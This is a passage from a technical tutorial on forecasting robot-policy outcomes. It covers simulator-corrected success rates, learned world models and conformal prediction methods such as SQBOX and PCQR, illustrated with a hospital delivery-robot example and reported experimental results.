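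To make the pairs agree better, they used the same random seed in both runs of a pair. They also averaged the simulated score over 20 starting positions within a 2 cm square around the real one. All intervals had a confidence level of 90% and used 60 paired trials:

| Policy and conditions | Correlation between paired scores | Real trials saved |
|---|---|---|
| Tomato policy | 0.72 | Over 25% |
| π0, four object positions | 0.59 | Over 20% |
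| π0, without the hardest position | −0.05 | None |

For the tomato policy, 700 extra simulated runs reduced the interval's width from 0.187 to 0.16. In the last row, π0 did well from all three remaining positions, and the simulator could not predict the small differences that were left. Badithela and colleagues also increased the number of simulated runs to 50,000 for π0 with four positions, but the interval stopped shrinking by 5,000 because the 60 pairs limit the precision of the correction.

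The guarantee assumes that the extra simulated conditions come from the same distribution as the real ones. SureSim's experiments met this assumption only approximately, because most of the simulated objects had no real counterpart in the laboratory.

Pairs can also be hard to obtain. A hospital may have records from an older version of the robot, or from a different building, that nobody can reproduce in a simulator. *X4Val* (Luo, Watson and colleagues, 2026) trains a network on such data to predict the real outcome, then uses its predictions in place of $f$ in the formula. The correction comes from real trials that were not used to train the network, so biased predictions do not bias the result. In tests on driving and robot manipulation, this method reduced the variance of the estimate by up to 38.4%.

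Chen and Weng avoid pairs by using simulators only to decide how to bet. For each candidate value $m$ of the real success rate, an imaginary gambler starts with 1 unit and bets against $m$ before every real trial. If $m$ is correct, the bets are fair, and the chance that the gambler ever reaches 20 units is at most 5%. So if the gambler reaches 20 units, that value of $m$ can be ruled out.

For example, suppose $m = 0.9$ and the simulators suggest a lower rate. One fair bet multiplies the gambler's wealth by 0.8 after a success and by 2.8 after a failure, since $0.9 \times 0.8 + 0.1 \times 2.8 = 1$. After 14 successes and 6 failures, the wealth is $0.8^{14} \times 2.8^{6} \approx 21$, which is enough to reject a success rate of 90%. Better simulators lead to better bets and a quicker answer, but the answer is valid even if the simulators are bad, and the user can stop at any time. The resulting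 intervals were on average 51.6% narrower than those of nine other methods, in a comparison that did not include SureSim.

SureSim, X4Val and the betting method all estimate an average over many starting conditions, which for SureSim are objects and positions. The nurse's corrected success rate of 76% is likewise an average over quiet and crowded corridors. None of the three methods gives an interval for the next run, whereas calibration on recorded runs can.

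The average correction may be wrong for tonight's forecast. The simulator gave a failure rate of 4% from $s_0$, and in the paired trials it was 14 points too optimistic on average, which suggests a real rate of 18%. But suppose half of those trials were in quiet corridors, where the simulator was accurate, and half in crowded ones, where it was 28 points too optimistic. The average gap would still be 14 points, but the real failure rate tonight would be either 4% or 32%, depending on whether the corridors were crowded. To measure the gap for $s_0$, the nurse would need to run the policy for real from that state repeatedly, starting with tonight's delivery.

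### Forecasts from learned world models

Building a simulator of a hospital by hand takes a lot of work. A *world model* is a simulator that a neural network learns from recordings. It predicts what happens next, given the situation so far and the next action.

In *Competency Assessment for Autonomous Agents using Deep Generative Models*, Acharya, Russell and Ahmed (2022) used a learned simulator to make forecasts before a run. They trained the network on runs with random actions so that it could work with any policy. From a single observed start state, they generated 100 possible runs, counted the outcomes, and turned the counts into statements such as "83% confidence in ball reaching target within 15 seconds". In a task where a simulated arm pushes a ball, the Brier score (lower is better) over 1,000 start states was 0.088, compared with 0.162 for a network that predicted only one future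 per start state. The test environments were themselves simulated, and 12 numbers were enough to describe the state of the arm and ball. The model also did not account for its own uncertainty from limited training data.

More recent world models generate video. The policy receives generated camera images in place of real ones and chooses an action. The model then generates the next images, and the process repeats. At the end, a person or another AI model judges from the video whether the task succeeded.

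Several studies have compared simulated success rates with real ones. *PlayWorld* (2026) ran each policy 20 times on a real robot and 50 times in the world model. *Physical Canvas* (2026) compared three types of policy on four tasks, using a world model trained with and without information about the physical state. Google DeepMind's *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025) used more than 1,600 real trials of eight policies. One of its tests measured how a single policy's success rate changed with a new background, added distracting objects or a different object to pick up.

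| World model | Comparison | Correlation with real success rates |
|---|---|---|
| *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* | Six policies | 0.983 |
| *Physical Canvas*, with state information | Four tasks, averaged | 0.885 |
| *PlayWorld* | Various policies | 0.877 |
| *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* | One policy in changed scenes | 0.86 |
| *Physical Canvas*, without state information | Four tasks, averaged | 0.602 |

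The highest figure comes from *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations*, which gave its world model the first image and the policy's whole sequence of actions. A user could not do this test before running the policy, because the policy chooses each action in response to what the cameras show, so the sequence is not known in advance. *WorldLine* (2026) also supplied the actions, but tested the harder task of predicting whether each run would succeed. The best model was right 74% of the time.

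Even when the correlation is high, the simulated success rates can be wrong. The Veo simulator ranked the eight policies correctly but gave success rates that were too low. Both world models in *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026) made the tasks easier than they really were, so their success rates were too high. That comparison had only five real runs per task and policy, so its estimates of the size of the error are rough.

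Overoptimism often comes from the model generating events that would not really happen. In *DreamTrue* (2026), a standard world model showed robots completing tasks after failed grasps. Measured against a conventional simulator, its success rates were off by an average of 12.92 percentage points, which additional training reduced to 7.08. The Veo simulator sometimes made a new object appear while the gripper was touching a different one. Similarly, a delivery robot could pass a simulated test if the bed blocking its path vanished from the video.

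Long runs are harder still, because each generated image becomes part of the input for the next and small errors build up. The Veo tests lasted 8 seconds per run, but a trip to another ward takes minutes. In *GigaWorld-1*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026) chained 324,000 generated video segments into runs of 20 to 30 and had people rate how well each run matched the real one. Models that produced convincing short clips often did poorly over 40 seconds. Some common measures of video quality were also misleading. Background stability, for instance, had a correlation of −0.45 with the human ratings, since a model can score well on it by generating a still picture and ignoring the robot's actions.

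Shortcuts that save computing time can also change a simulator's results. Video models build each image in several steps, and using fewer is faster. In *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents* (2026), some models using only two steps ranked the robot policy Octo above OpenVLA, although OpenVLA does better in reality.

Someone deciding whether to run a policy from a particular start state most needs to know whether the forecast changes when the situation does. *WorldFailBench* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) compared seven world models with reference runs in a conventional simulator. Across five policies, the best model's success rates had a correlation of 0.597 with the reference. Repeating the reference runs gave a correlation of 0.942, so chance accounts for little of the shortfall.

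They then looked for small changes in an object's position, orientation or size that lowered a policy's success rate in the reference simulator by at least 30 percentage points. They found 60 such cases and tested all seven world models on each. In 95.2% of these comparisons, the world model understated how much the success rate changed. In one case, turning a bottle another 20 degrees cut the success rate from 100% to 0%. Four models predicted the policy would do better after the turn, one predicted no change, and two predicted a drop of only 20 points. A world model with this weakness might give the nurse nearly the same forecast whether the bed stood against the wall or across the corridor.

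## Building a guaranteed interval from recorded runs

Records of real runs don't contain a simulator's errors. If a hospital has logged earlier deliveries, its engineers can measure how far a forecasting model missed on each one and use those errors to set the width of an interval for the next run. *Conformal prediction* does this with a stated error rate, however poor the model and whatever the cost distribution. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) traces the method to papers by Vovk, Gammerman and others in 1998 and 1999.

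### The rank argument

Suppose the engineers want to predict the total cost of a delivery from its start state. They fit a model to some of the recorded runs and hold back 199 others as calibration runs. For each calibration run, they subtract the predicted cost from the actual cost to get an error.

The error of tonight's delivery is not yet known. If tonight's run comes from the same process as the 199 recorded ones, its error is equally likely to rank anywhere from 1st to 200th when all 200 errors are sorted from smallest to largest. The probability that it is among the 180 smallest is therefore 180/200, or 90%.

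The engineers can compute the upper limit from the 199 recorded errors, without knowing tonight's. If no errors are tied, tonight's error is among the 180 smallest of all 200 exactly when it is below the 180th smallest recorded error. So if the 180th smallest recorded error is 9 units and the model predicts a cost of 25 for tonight, the upper limit is 34. To get a lower limit as well, the engineers would rank the absolute errors instead, then add the 180th smallest to the prediction for the upper limit and subtract it for the lower.

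In general, with $n$ calibration runs and an error rate of $\delta$, the error to use is the $k$th smallest, where

$$k = \lceil (1-\delta)(n+1) \rceil$$

and the brackets mean rounding up. For 199 runs, this gives:

| Error rate | Recorded error that sets the limit |
|---|---|
| 20% | 160th smallest |
| 10% | 180th smallest |
| 5% | 190th smallest |
| 1% | 198th smallest |
| 0.5% | 199th smallest (the largest) |
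| Below 0.5% | None |

With 199 calibration runs, an error rate below 0.5% would require the 200th smallest error, which does not exist, so the method cannot give a finite limit. An error rate of $\delta$ requires at least $(1-\delta)/\delta$ calibration runs, which is 999 for an error rate of 0.1%.

The $n+1$ in the formula matters most when there are few runs. With 10 runs and a target of 90% coverage, the formula selects the 10th smallest error, and the next error will fall below it with probability 10/11, or about 91%. Using $n$ instead would select the 9th smallest, which lowers the probability to 9/11, or about 82%.

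### What the argument assumes

The rank argument requires the runs to be exchangeable, which means that reordering them does not change their joint distribution. Independent runs from one fixed process are exchangeable, and so are runs drawn at random, without replacement, from a fixed archive.

The coverage is at least $1-\delta$ even if the model's predictions are bad, but the recorded errors are then large and the interval is wide. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that coverage is also at most $1-\delta+1/(n+1)$ when no two errors are equal. With 199 runs and a 10% error rate, this upper limit is 90.5%.

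The guarantee holds only if the engineers have not already used the calibration runs for anything else. A model usually fits its own training runs better than new ones, so its errors on those runs would understate its errors on new runs. Picking the better of two models by their errors on the calibration runs also invalidates the guarantee, though less obviously. *Hiding a Gap Does Not Close It* (2026), which calibrates forecasts of what a fixed control policy will achieve, adds that any update to the policy requires a new calibration with new runs.

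A run of 50 steps counts as one calibration example, not 50, because costs at neighbouring steps of the same delivery depend on each other. The steps are therefore not exchangeable, though whole runs can be. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* calibrates on full trajectories for this reason. *Control Barrier–Value Functions under Partial Observability* (2026) assumes only that whole runs are exchangeable and allows any dependence between the steps within a run.

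### Adapting the width to the start state

The simple method adds the same margin of 9 units to every prediction. This makes the interval too wide for a delivery along an empty corridor, where costs hardly vary, and perhaps too narrow when there is a queue at the lift.

*Quantile regression* predicts the spread as well as the level. Ordinary regression looks for the prediction with the smallest squared errors, which is the mean. To predict the $\alpha$ quantile instead, quantile regression minimises the *pinball loss*. For an outcome $y$ and a prediction $\hat{y}$, this is

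$$\max\{\,(1-\alpha)\,(\hat{y} - y),\;\; \alpha\,(y - \hat{y})\,\}.$$

With $\alpha = 0.95$, the loss is 0.95 for each unit a prediction is too low and 0.05 for each unit it is too high. Policy B from earlier has a cost of 20 in nine runs out of ten and 70 in the tenth. Raising a prediction between 20 and 70 by one unit reduces the loss by 0.95 in 10% of runs and increases it by 0.05 in the other 90%. Averaged over all runs, that is a decrease of 0.095 and an increase of 0.045, so the average loss keeps falling until the prediction reaches 70, which is the 0.95 quantile.

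For a 90% interval, the engineers would fit the 0.05 and 0.95 quantiles. Romano, Patterson and Candès (2019), in *Conformalized Quantile Regression*, found that such intervals can fall well short of their intended coverage when they come from neural networks, and correct them with calibration runs. For run $i$ with start state $s_i$ and outcome $y_i$, the score is

$$E_i = \max\{\,q_{lo}(s_i) - y_i,\;\; y_i - q_{hi}(s_i)\,\}.$$

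The score is the distance by which the outcome fell outside the interval, and it is negative if the outcome fell inside. The $k$th smallest score, with $k$ as before, is then added to the upper limit and subtracted from the lower one.

Suppose the predicted interval is 8 to 14 for a quiet corridor and 15 to 40 for a crowded one. A correction of 3 widens the intervals to 5 to 17 and 12 to 43. If the original intervals were too wide, the correction can be negative, which shrinks them.

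Romano and colleagues compared this method with the fixed-width method on simulated data whose spread varied a lot. Both had about 91% coverage for a 90% target, but the average interval length was 1.99, compared with 2.91 for the fixed-width method. *A comparison of some conformal quantile regression methods* (2019) proves that if the quantile estimates become exact as the data grow, and some further assumptions hold, the corrected intervals approach the narrowest ones that have the right coverage from every start state. With a finite number of runs, the coverage guarantee holds only on average over start states.

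### One guarantee for the whole trajectory

So far, the interval covers a single number, such as the final cost. A user who wants limits at all 50 steps needs a joint guarantee, because 50 separate 90% intervals can all be correct together in far fewer than 90% of runs.

The simplest solution is the Bonferroni correction, which splits the error rate between the steps. If each of 50 intervals has an error rate of 0.2%, the probability that at least one fails is at most $50 \times 0.2\% = 10\%$. *Conformal Prediction Algorithms for Time Series Forecasting* (2026) uses this method for forecasts of whole series.

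But an error rate of 0.2% requires at least $0.998/0.002 = 499$ calibration runs. With the hospital's 199 runs, no step would have a finite limit. *Unit-Level Conformal Inference for Panel Counterfactuals* (2026) describes the same problem in data that follow many units over time, where a Bonferroni band is infinitely wide if there are too few units. Even with exactly 499 runs, the limit at each step would be the largest error across all runs at that step, so a single very unusual delivery could determine it.

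Bonferroni is also wasteful when failures occur together. A delivery that is over its cost limit at step 30 is usually still over it at step 31, yet the correction counts the two failures separately.

Scoring each run by its worst step avoids both problems. A run stays within all 50 limits exactly when its worst step is within the limit, so the rank argument applies unchanged to one number per run. With 199 runs and a 10% error rate, the limit is again the 180th smallest score.

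*Probabilistic Reachable-Action Verification of Visuomotor Policies via Set-Based Training* (2026) uses this kind of score for camera-guided robot policies, measuring how far their actions deviate, in the worst case, when the camera moves. It calibrates on 200 starting situations, so a 99% guarantee uses the 199th smallest score. *Think Before You Forecast* (2026) uses this kind of score to build 90% bands for 96-step forecasts. With a constant scale for the errors, the bands contained between 88.3% and 89.5% of whole trajectories, depending on the forecasting model. Letting the scale vary between forecasts raised this to at least 90.0% but made the bands about 20% wider. The guarantee for these bands was only approximate, because successive stretches of the same time series are not fully exchangeable.

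### SBOX: a band around the average run

Dietterich and Hostetler first solve a simpler problem, in which the band does not depend on the start state. Their method, SBOX (short for "scaled box"), uses a first group of runs to estimate the mean $\hat\mu_t$ and standard deviation $\hat\sigma_t$ of the behaviour measure at each step. Every run $i$ in a second group gets the score

$$c_i = \max_t \frac{|b_{i,t} - \hat\mu_t|}{\hat\sigma_t}.$$

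A score of 2.5 means that the run was never more than 2.5 standard deviations from the average. Let $\beta$ be the $k$th smallest score, with $k$ computed from the size of the second group. The band is then

$$\hat\mu_t \pm \beta\,\hat\sigma_t \quad \text{for every step } t.$$

Dividing by $\hat\sigma_t$ adjusts the band's width to how much the total cost of a delivery varies at each step, which is little after one step and a lot after 50. Without this scaling, the late steps would determine nearly all the scores, and the band would be as wide at step 1 as at step 50.

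### SQBOX: a band that depends on the start state

The full method, SQBOX, combines this with quantile regression. Suppose the hospital has 1,099 recorded deliveries. The engineers divide them at random into groups of 800, 100 and 199, then proceed as follows.

1. They use the 800 runs to fit two quantile regressions for each step, which predict a low and a high quantile of the cost so far from the start state. These form an *inner band* from $q_{lo,t}(s_0)$ to $q_{hi,t}(s_0)$.
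2. For each of the other 299 runs, they compute the *exceedance* at every step, which is the distance by which the run was outside its inner band:
$$x_{i,t} = \max\{\,0,\;\; q_{lo,t}(s_i) - b_{i,t},\;\; b_{i,t} - q_{hi,t}(s_i)\,\}.$$
3. They use the 100 runs to estimate the typical size of the exceedances at each step, $\hat\sigma_t = \sqrt{\frac{1}{100}\sum_i x_{i,t}^2}$.
4. They give each of the 199 runs a score equal to its largest scaled exceedance, $c_i = \max_t x_{i,t}/\hat\sigma_t$.
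5. They sort the 199 scores and take the 180th smallest as $\beta$, for an error rate of 10%.
6. For tonight's start state, they widen the inner band by $\beta\hat\sigma_t$ on each side:
$$lo_t = q_{lo,t}(s_0) - \beta\hat\sigma_t, \qquad hi_t = q_{hi,t}(s_0) + \beta\hat\sigma_t.$$

Tonight's run leaves this final band at some step if and only if its score is above $\beta$. The inner band and the scales come from other runs, so the 199 scores and tonight's score are exchangeable. By the rank argument, tonight's run has a probability of at least 90% of staying inside the band at every step.

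The inner band needs its own error rate, $\delta'$. Dietterich and Hostetler found that setting $\delta'$ equal to $\delta$ could make the inner band so wide that many exceedances were zero, which made the estimates of $\hat\sigma_t$ poor. They recommend making $\delta'$ large enough that most exceedances are above zero. Because exceedances are never negative, SQBOX can only widen the inner band, whereas the correction by Romano and colleagues can also shrink it.

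The inner band depends on the start state, but the correction $\beta\hat\sigma_t$ is the same for every run, so failures can be more common from some start states than others.

The same calculation works for several behaviour measures at once, such as cost and battery use. The score is then the largest scaled exceedance over all measures and steps. A nurse who cares only about high costs could drop the lower limit and count only exceedances above the inner band.

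### A small example

Take deliveries of three steps, with four calibration runs and an error rate of 20%. From earlier runs, the engineers have the following inner bands for the cost so far, and typical exceedances of 0.5, 1 and 2 at the three steps:

| Start state | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet corridor | 1 to 3 | 2 to 6 | 4 to 9 |
| Crowded corridor | 2 to 6 | 5 to 12 | 8 to 18 |

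The four calibration runs get these scores:

| Run | Corridor | Cost so far | Exceedances | Scaled exceedances | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Quiet | 2, 5, 10 | 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | Crowded | 7, 13, 18 | 1, 1, 0 | 2, 1, 0 | 2 |
| 3 | Quiet | 1, 1, 3 | 0, 1, 1 | 0, 1, 0.5 | 1 |
| 4 | Crowded | 5, 12, 21 | 0, 0, 3 | 0, 0, 1.5 | 1.5 |

Run 4 went furthest outside its band, by 3 units at the last step. Run 2 was only 1 unit outside its band, at step 1, but it has the highest score because a miss of that size is unusual so early in a run.

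The rank is $\lceil 0.8 \times 5 \rceil = 4$, so $\beta$ is the largest score, 2. The correction is therefore 1, 2 and 4 units at the three steps:

| Start state | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet corridor | 0 to 4 | 0 to 8 | 0 to 13 |
| Crowded corridor | 1 to 7 | 3 to 14 | 4 to 22 |

A fifth run has at least an 80% probability of staying inside its band at all three steps. If the engineers accepted an error rate of 40%, the rank would be 3 and $\beta$ would be 1.5. The upper limit for a crowded corridor at step 1 would then be 6.75, and run 2 would fall outside the band.

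### Why coverage depends on the calibration runs

The 90% in the guarantee is an average over many possible sets of calibration runs. A hospital that happened to record 199 unusually smooth deliveries would get a band that was too narrow, and its true coverage for later deliveries might be 86%. Another hospital with the same robot might get 93%.

If the runs are independent and there are no ties, this coverage follows a known distribution,

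$$\text{coverage} \sim \text{Beta}(k,\; n+1-k),$$

with a mean of $k/(n+1)$. When $(1-\delta)(n+1)$ is a whole number, the standard deviation is

$$\sqrt{\frac{\delta(1-\delta)}{n+2}}.$$

For 199 runs at a 10% error rate, coverage averages 90% across calibration sets, with a standard deviation of 2.1 percentage points. About 47% of calibration sets give coverage below 90%.

More calibration runs reduce the spread in coverage but do not raise the average. Lindemann, Zhao and colleagues checked the average in *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction* (2024), using a simulated robot that located two target areas with noisy sensors. They computed 95% limits on the sensor error 500 times, each time using new calibration data and testing the limit on one new measurement. The limits held in 96.3% of cases with 100 calibration examples, 94.7% with 500 and 95.7% with 1,000.

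Marques (2023), in *Universal distribution of the empirical coverage in split conformal prediction*, calculates how many calibration runs are needed to have a 90% chance that the coverage is close to its target:

| Target coverage | Runs to be within 5 points | Runs to be within 1 point |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 170 | 4,326 |
| 90% | 90 | 2,429 |
| 95% | 22 | 1,270 |

As a rough guide, *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) suggests using about 1,000 recorded runs for calibration, which typically gives coverage between 88% and 92% for a 90% target.

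A hospital calibrates once and then uses the result for many deliveries, so it may want more protection against an unlucky calibration set. Dietterich and Hostetler's variants SBOXCI and SQBOXCI replace $\beta$ with an upper confidence bound on the quantile that $\beta$ estimates. They are meant to give coverage of at least $1-\delta$ in a fraction $1-\delta$ of calibration sets.

According to the Beta distribution, using the 185th smallest score from 199 runs instead of the 180th gives coverage of at least 90% for about 90% of calibration sets. This widens the band and raises average coverage to 92.5%. Dietterich and Hostetler compute their bound with a 1992 method by Nyblom that interpolates between neighbouring scores, so their result can differ slightly. Lindemann and colleagues give a simpler formula based on Hoeffding's inequality, but it is more conservative and would select the 196th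 score.

This stronger guarantee needs more data at low error rates. Dietterich and Hostetler tested both approaches by estimating quantiles of a very heavy-tailed distribution, using 1,000 trials for each sample size. The standard estimate was too low in about half of the trials. The upper confidence bound met its target in every setting except the 99% quantile with 200 or 400 data points. No rank-based method could have met the target with so few points, because even the largest of 400 values has a 1.8% chance ($0.99^{400}$) of being below the true 99% quantile, and the target allowed only 1%. Meeting it requires at least 459 values.

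### Limiting the total exceedance

Dietterich and Hostetler also offer an alternative that leaves the inner band as it is and limits the total amount by which the run will stray outside it. The score of each calibration run is the sum of its exceedances,

$$c_i = \sum_{t=1}^{H} x_{i,t},$$

and the $k$th smallest sum is the limit for the next run. There is no scaling, so the 100 runs that SQBOX uses for this purpose can join the calibration runs. Dietterich and Hostetler recommend using $\delta$ itself as the error rate of the inner band, because the total exceedance should be small.

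In the three-step example, with the same inner bands, the sums are 1, 2, 2 and 3, so the limit at a 20% error rate is 3. A crowded delivery should therefore go outside its inner bands by a total of at most 3 units, such as 3 units at one step or 1 unit at each of the three steps.

The exceedance at any one step cannot be larger than the total, so this guarantee also limits the cost at each step. For a crowded corridor, it gives an upper limit of 9 at step 1, compared with 7 from SQBOX, and 21 at step 3, compared with 22. Over 50 steps, small exceedances can add up, so the total gives only a loose limit on any single step.

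### Two test tasks

Dietterich and Hostetler tested these methods on two simulated tasks, both with hand-written policies. The methods use only the recorded behaviour, so they work the same way for a learned policy.

On each of the seven river edges in the tamarisk problem, the policy can do nothing, kill an invading tree, plant a native one, or do both in the same step. Every action has a cost, every invaded edge adds a cost at each step, and a budget limits the spending per step. The policy follows a fixed list of priorities, starting with planting native trees in empty edges in the middle of the network. Chance affects how the trees die and spread.

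The other task is a battle in the video game StarCraft 2. A blue team of 5 to 20 units advances on a red team of 5 to 10, and the game's rules control the fighting. At step 14, the red team receives between 0 and 15 more units, and the start state contains no information about how many. The blue team gains 1 point for each red unit it destroys and loses 1 point for each of its own units destroyed. The behaviour measure is the running total of these points over 57 steps.

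For both tasks, the researchers used 250, 500, 1,000 or 2,000 runs to fit the quantile regressions and the same number for calibration. In the tamarisk task, they used 100 of the calibration runs to estimate the scales. They combined the four sizes with error rates of 20%, 10%, 5% and 1%, which made 16 configurations. Each quantile regression was a quantile random forest, which uses 1,000 decision trees to group similar start states and estimates quantiles from the runs in each group.

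Dietterich and Hostetler measured coverage on 5,000 further runs. A finite test set adds random variation to the measured coverage, as *Distribution-Free Finite-Sample Guarantees and Split Conformal Prediction* (2022) points out. They therefore counted a configuration as a success if the upper end of a one-sided 99% confidence interval for the coverage reached the target. This test is lenient, since a method with a 90% target could pass with a measured coverage of about 89%.

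These are the numbers of configurations that reached the target:

| Method | Tamarisk | StarCraft 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Quantile regression alone | 0 of 16 | 0 of 16 |
| SQBOX | 16 of 16 | 6 of 16 |
| SQBOXCI | 16 of 16 | 16 of 16 |
| Total exceedance | 16 of 16 | 9 of 16 |
| Total exceedance with upper confidence bound | 16 of 16 | 16 of 16 |

Quantile regression alone failed everywhere, partly because it predicts each step separately and doesn't account for the 50 or more steps at which a run can leave the band. SQBOX's ten failures in StarCraft do not contradict its guarantee, because the guarantee is an average over calibration sets and each test used only one division of the data. But a user also has only one calibration set, so the results favour SQBOXCI when falling short of the stated coverage would be serious. In the tamarisk task, SQBOX was the better choice because it reached the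 target coverage with narrower bands.

### How wide the bands are

The bands adjusted sensibly to the start state. For a river with one tamarisk and six native trees, the 90% band correctly predicted a low total cost. With four tamarisks and three native trees, the band was wide because the cost depends heavily on where the seeds spread. One run that began with six tamarisks and one native tree went outside its band. In that run, tamarisks replaced six native trees that died, and one edge needed treatment four times.

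In StarCraft, the 90% band ranged from −6 to +12 points for 6 blue units against 5 red ones, and from −6 to +14 for 18 against 6. Both bands include clear losses and clear wins, so they would be little help to someone deciding whether to send the blue team into battle. The bands are probably this wide mainly because the reinforcements are unknown, and more calibration runs would not remove that uncertainty.

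Lower error rates make the bands wider. In the tamarisk task, the correction to the inner band grew rapidly as the error rate fell from 20% to 1%. The increase was much smaller in StarCraft, which Dietterich and Hostetler attribute to less randomness in that task.

The limits on total exceedance show a similar pattern. For tamarisk, they were below 10 units at error rates of 5% and above, but between 22 and 414 units at 1%. With limits that large, a run can stray so far outside the inner band that the band no longer describes its likely behaviour. In StarCraft, with the upper confidence bound, most limits were between 1 and 3 points, and the highest, at an error rate of 1%, was 25.

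A separate simulation compared the joint band with the Bonferroni method. The researchers drew 2,000 ten-coordinate points from a normal distribution, built the bands, tested them on 5,000 new points and repeated this 100 times. Bonferroni did well when the coordinates were independent. At a 10% error rate, for example, its coverage was at least 89.6% in nine out of ten repetitions.

When every pair of coordinates had a correlation of 0.9, Bonferroni was too conservative. With a target of 80%, it covered at least 93.7% of new points in four repetitions out of five, and its intervals were 33% wider than SBOX's and 30% wider than SBOXCI's. At a 1% error rate, they were still 16% and 7% wider, respectively. A delivery robot's total costs at successive steps are also strongly correlated, and there are 50 of them instead of 10, so the joint band should have a clear advantage over Bonferroni.

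### Tied scores and the number of runs

Repeated values can make the bands much too wide. When Dietterich and Hostetler first ran the StarCraft test, all rewards were whole numbers, so many calibration runs had the same score. In some cases, the ranks for error rates of 10%, 5% and 1% all landed on equal scores and so gave the same $\beta$. Coverage was then 98% even when the target was 90% or 95%. The guarantee still held, but the bands were wider than those targets required.

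Adding a little random noise (standard deviation 0.05) to the rewards separated the scores and solved the problem. A hospital that recorded times only in whole minutes could have the same problem and fix it the same way.

The bands also became tighter as the number of runs grew. Dietterich and Hostetler advise using at least 500 trajectories to estimate $\beta$ reasonably tightly, even with the upper confidence bound. Quantile regression needs separate runs, and their tests always used as many for it as for calibration, which brings the total to about 1,000. A robot that makes 50 deliveries a day would record that many runs in 20 days, provided nobody updates its policy in the meantime.

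## Computing the probability that a target will be met, before and during the run

SQBOX takes an error rate and gives a range of costs. The nurse instead has a fixed limit of 40 and needs the probability of staying within it. If the 90% upper bound for tonight is 43, the risk of exceeding 40 is probably above 10%, but the nurse can't tell whether it is 11% or 25%.

### Why the interval cannot simply be inverted

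An obvious idea is to compute intervals for many error rates and pick the one that ends at 40. Guyer and Dietterich (2022), in *Will My Robot Achieve My Goals?*, show that this can fail for conformalized quantile regression, the method by Romano and colleagues that widens or shrinks a predicted interval by a fixed number of units. Each error rate has its own correction. Suppose the model's 90% intervals were too wide on the calibration runs and its 80% intervals were too narrow. For tonight's start state, the corrections might then work out like this:

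| Interval | Predicted cost | Correction | Corrected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10 to 42 | −2 | 12 to 40 |
| 80% | 14 to 38 | +2 | 12 to 40 |

The same range now has two probabilities, and the method gives no way to choose between them. Corrected quantiles can also cross, so that a higher quantile has a lower cost.

### Correcting the probability instead of the cost

Guyer and Dietterich's solution, *probability-space conformalized quantile regression* (PCQR), keeps the predicted costs and corrects the probabilities attached to them. Suppose the range between the model's 10% and 90% quantiles contained only 74% of calibration outcomes, while the range between its 6% and 94% quantiles contained 80%. PCQR would use the second pair for an 80% interval. The predicted cost always rises with the quantile, so each interval comes from only one pair of quantiles, and the calculation also works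 in reverse, from an interval to its probability.

The reverse calculation uses the model's cumulative distribution function $\hat F(y \mid s)$, its estimated probability that a run from start state $s$ will cost $y$ or less. For each calibration run, the engineers compute $\alpha_i = \hat F(y_i \mid s_i)$, where $y_i$ is the actual cost. If the model were right, these values would be spread evenly between 0 and 1, and about 95% of them would be below 0.95. If only 92% are, an outcome that the model considers 95% likely should get a probability of about 92%. With $n$ calibration runs, the calibrated distribution is

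$$F^{cal}(y \mid s_0) = \frac{\#\{\,i : \alpha_i < \hat F(y \mid s_0)\,\} + \tfrac{1}{2}}{n+1}.$$

With the hospital's 199 calibration runs, tonight's forecast could look like this:

| Total cost at most | Model's probability | Calibration runs with lower $\alpha_i$ | Calibrated probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 10% | 24 | 12.25% |
| 30 | 80% | 150 | 75.25% |
| 40 | 95% | 184 | 92.25% |
| 60 | 99% | 195 | 97.75% |

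The failure probability for a limit of 40 is therefore 7.75%, and the expected gain from pressing GO is 2.25 units. The uncorrected model would have given an expected gain of 5 units. A nurse who could accept a limit of 60 would only have to read the failure probability from another row.

For a target with two ends, the user subtracts the probability of a cost below the lower end from the probability of a cost below the upper end. The probability of a cost between 15 and 40 is 80%, and Guyer and Dietterich add a margin of $1/(n+1)$ on each side, which gives a range of 79.5% to 80.5%.

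### What the theorem does not cover

By the rank argument, tonight's $\alpha$ is equally likely to take any rank among the 200 values. Guyer and Dietterich use this to prove that, for every probability $\beta$,

$$\beta - \frac{1}{2(n+1)} < \Pr\left(F^{cal}(y_{n+1} \mid s_{n+1}) \le \beta\right) \le \beta + \frac{1}{2(n+1)},$$

where $s_{n+1}$ and $y_{n+1}$ are the start state and cost of the next run. For example, the actual cost will be within the calibrated 90% quantile in 90% of runs, give or take a quarter of a percentage point. This is an average over start states and calibration sets. Any correct distribution has this property, but an incorrect one can have it too.

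Suppose half of all deliveries go through quiet corridors, where the model is too pessimistic and actual costs are spread evenly over the lower half of the predicted distribution. The other half go through crowded corridors, where actual costs are spread evenly over the upper half. Across all deliveries the $\alpha_i$ are evenly spread, so the calibration changes almost nothing. But if the predicted chance that a crowded delivery passes 40 is 8%, the true chance is 16%, because actual costs there all fall in the upper half of the predicted distribution. The nurse would start the robot and lose 6 units on average.

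The probability for this limit can also be wrong on average. If quiet deliveries never cost more than 40 and the model predicts this correctly, the average predicted failure rate is 4%, but the actual rate is 8%. So the theorem guarantees nothing about a particular start state or target. It also applies to one time step at a time, which matters once the robot is moving.

### Results on two simulated tasks

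Guyer and Dietterich tested PCQR on the tamarisk and StarCraft 2 tasks. They recorded 10,000 runs of each task and divided them at random into 2,500 for fitting, 2,500 for calibration and 5,000 for testing. They repeated the test with five different divisions. The 80% intervals computed before the first action contained the final total reward in 80.32% of test runs in StarCraft 2 and 79.89% in tamarisk, with standard deviations of 1.07 and 0.79 percentage points between divisions.

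The probabilities were tested using a target range that contained the middle 80% of final total rewards. At each step, the reward so far was subtracted from both ends of the range, and the probability that the remaining reward would fall within the adjusted range was estimated. Over all steps, the expected calibration error (the average gap between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies) was 0.013 for StarCraft and 0.004 for tamarisk.

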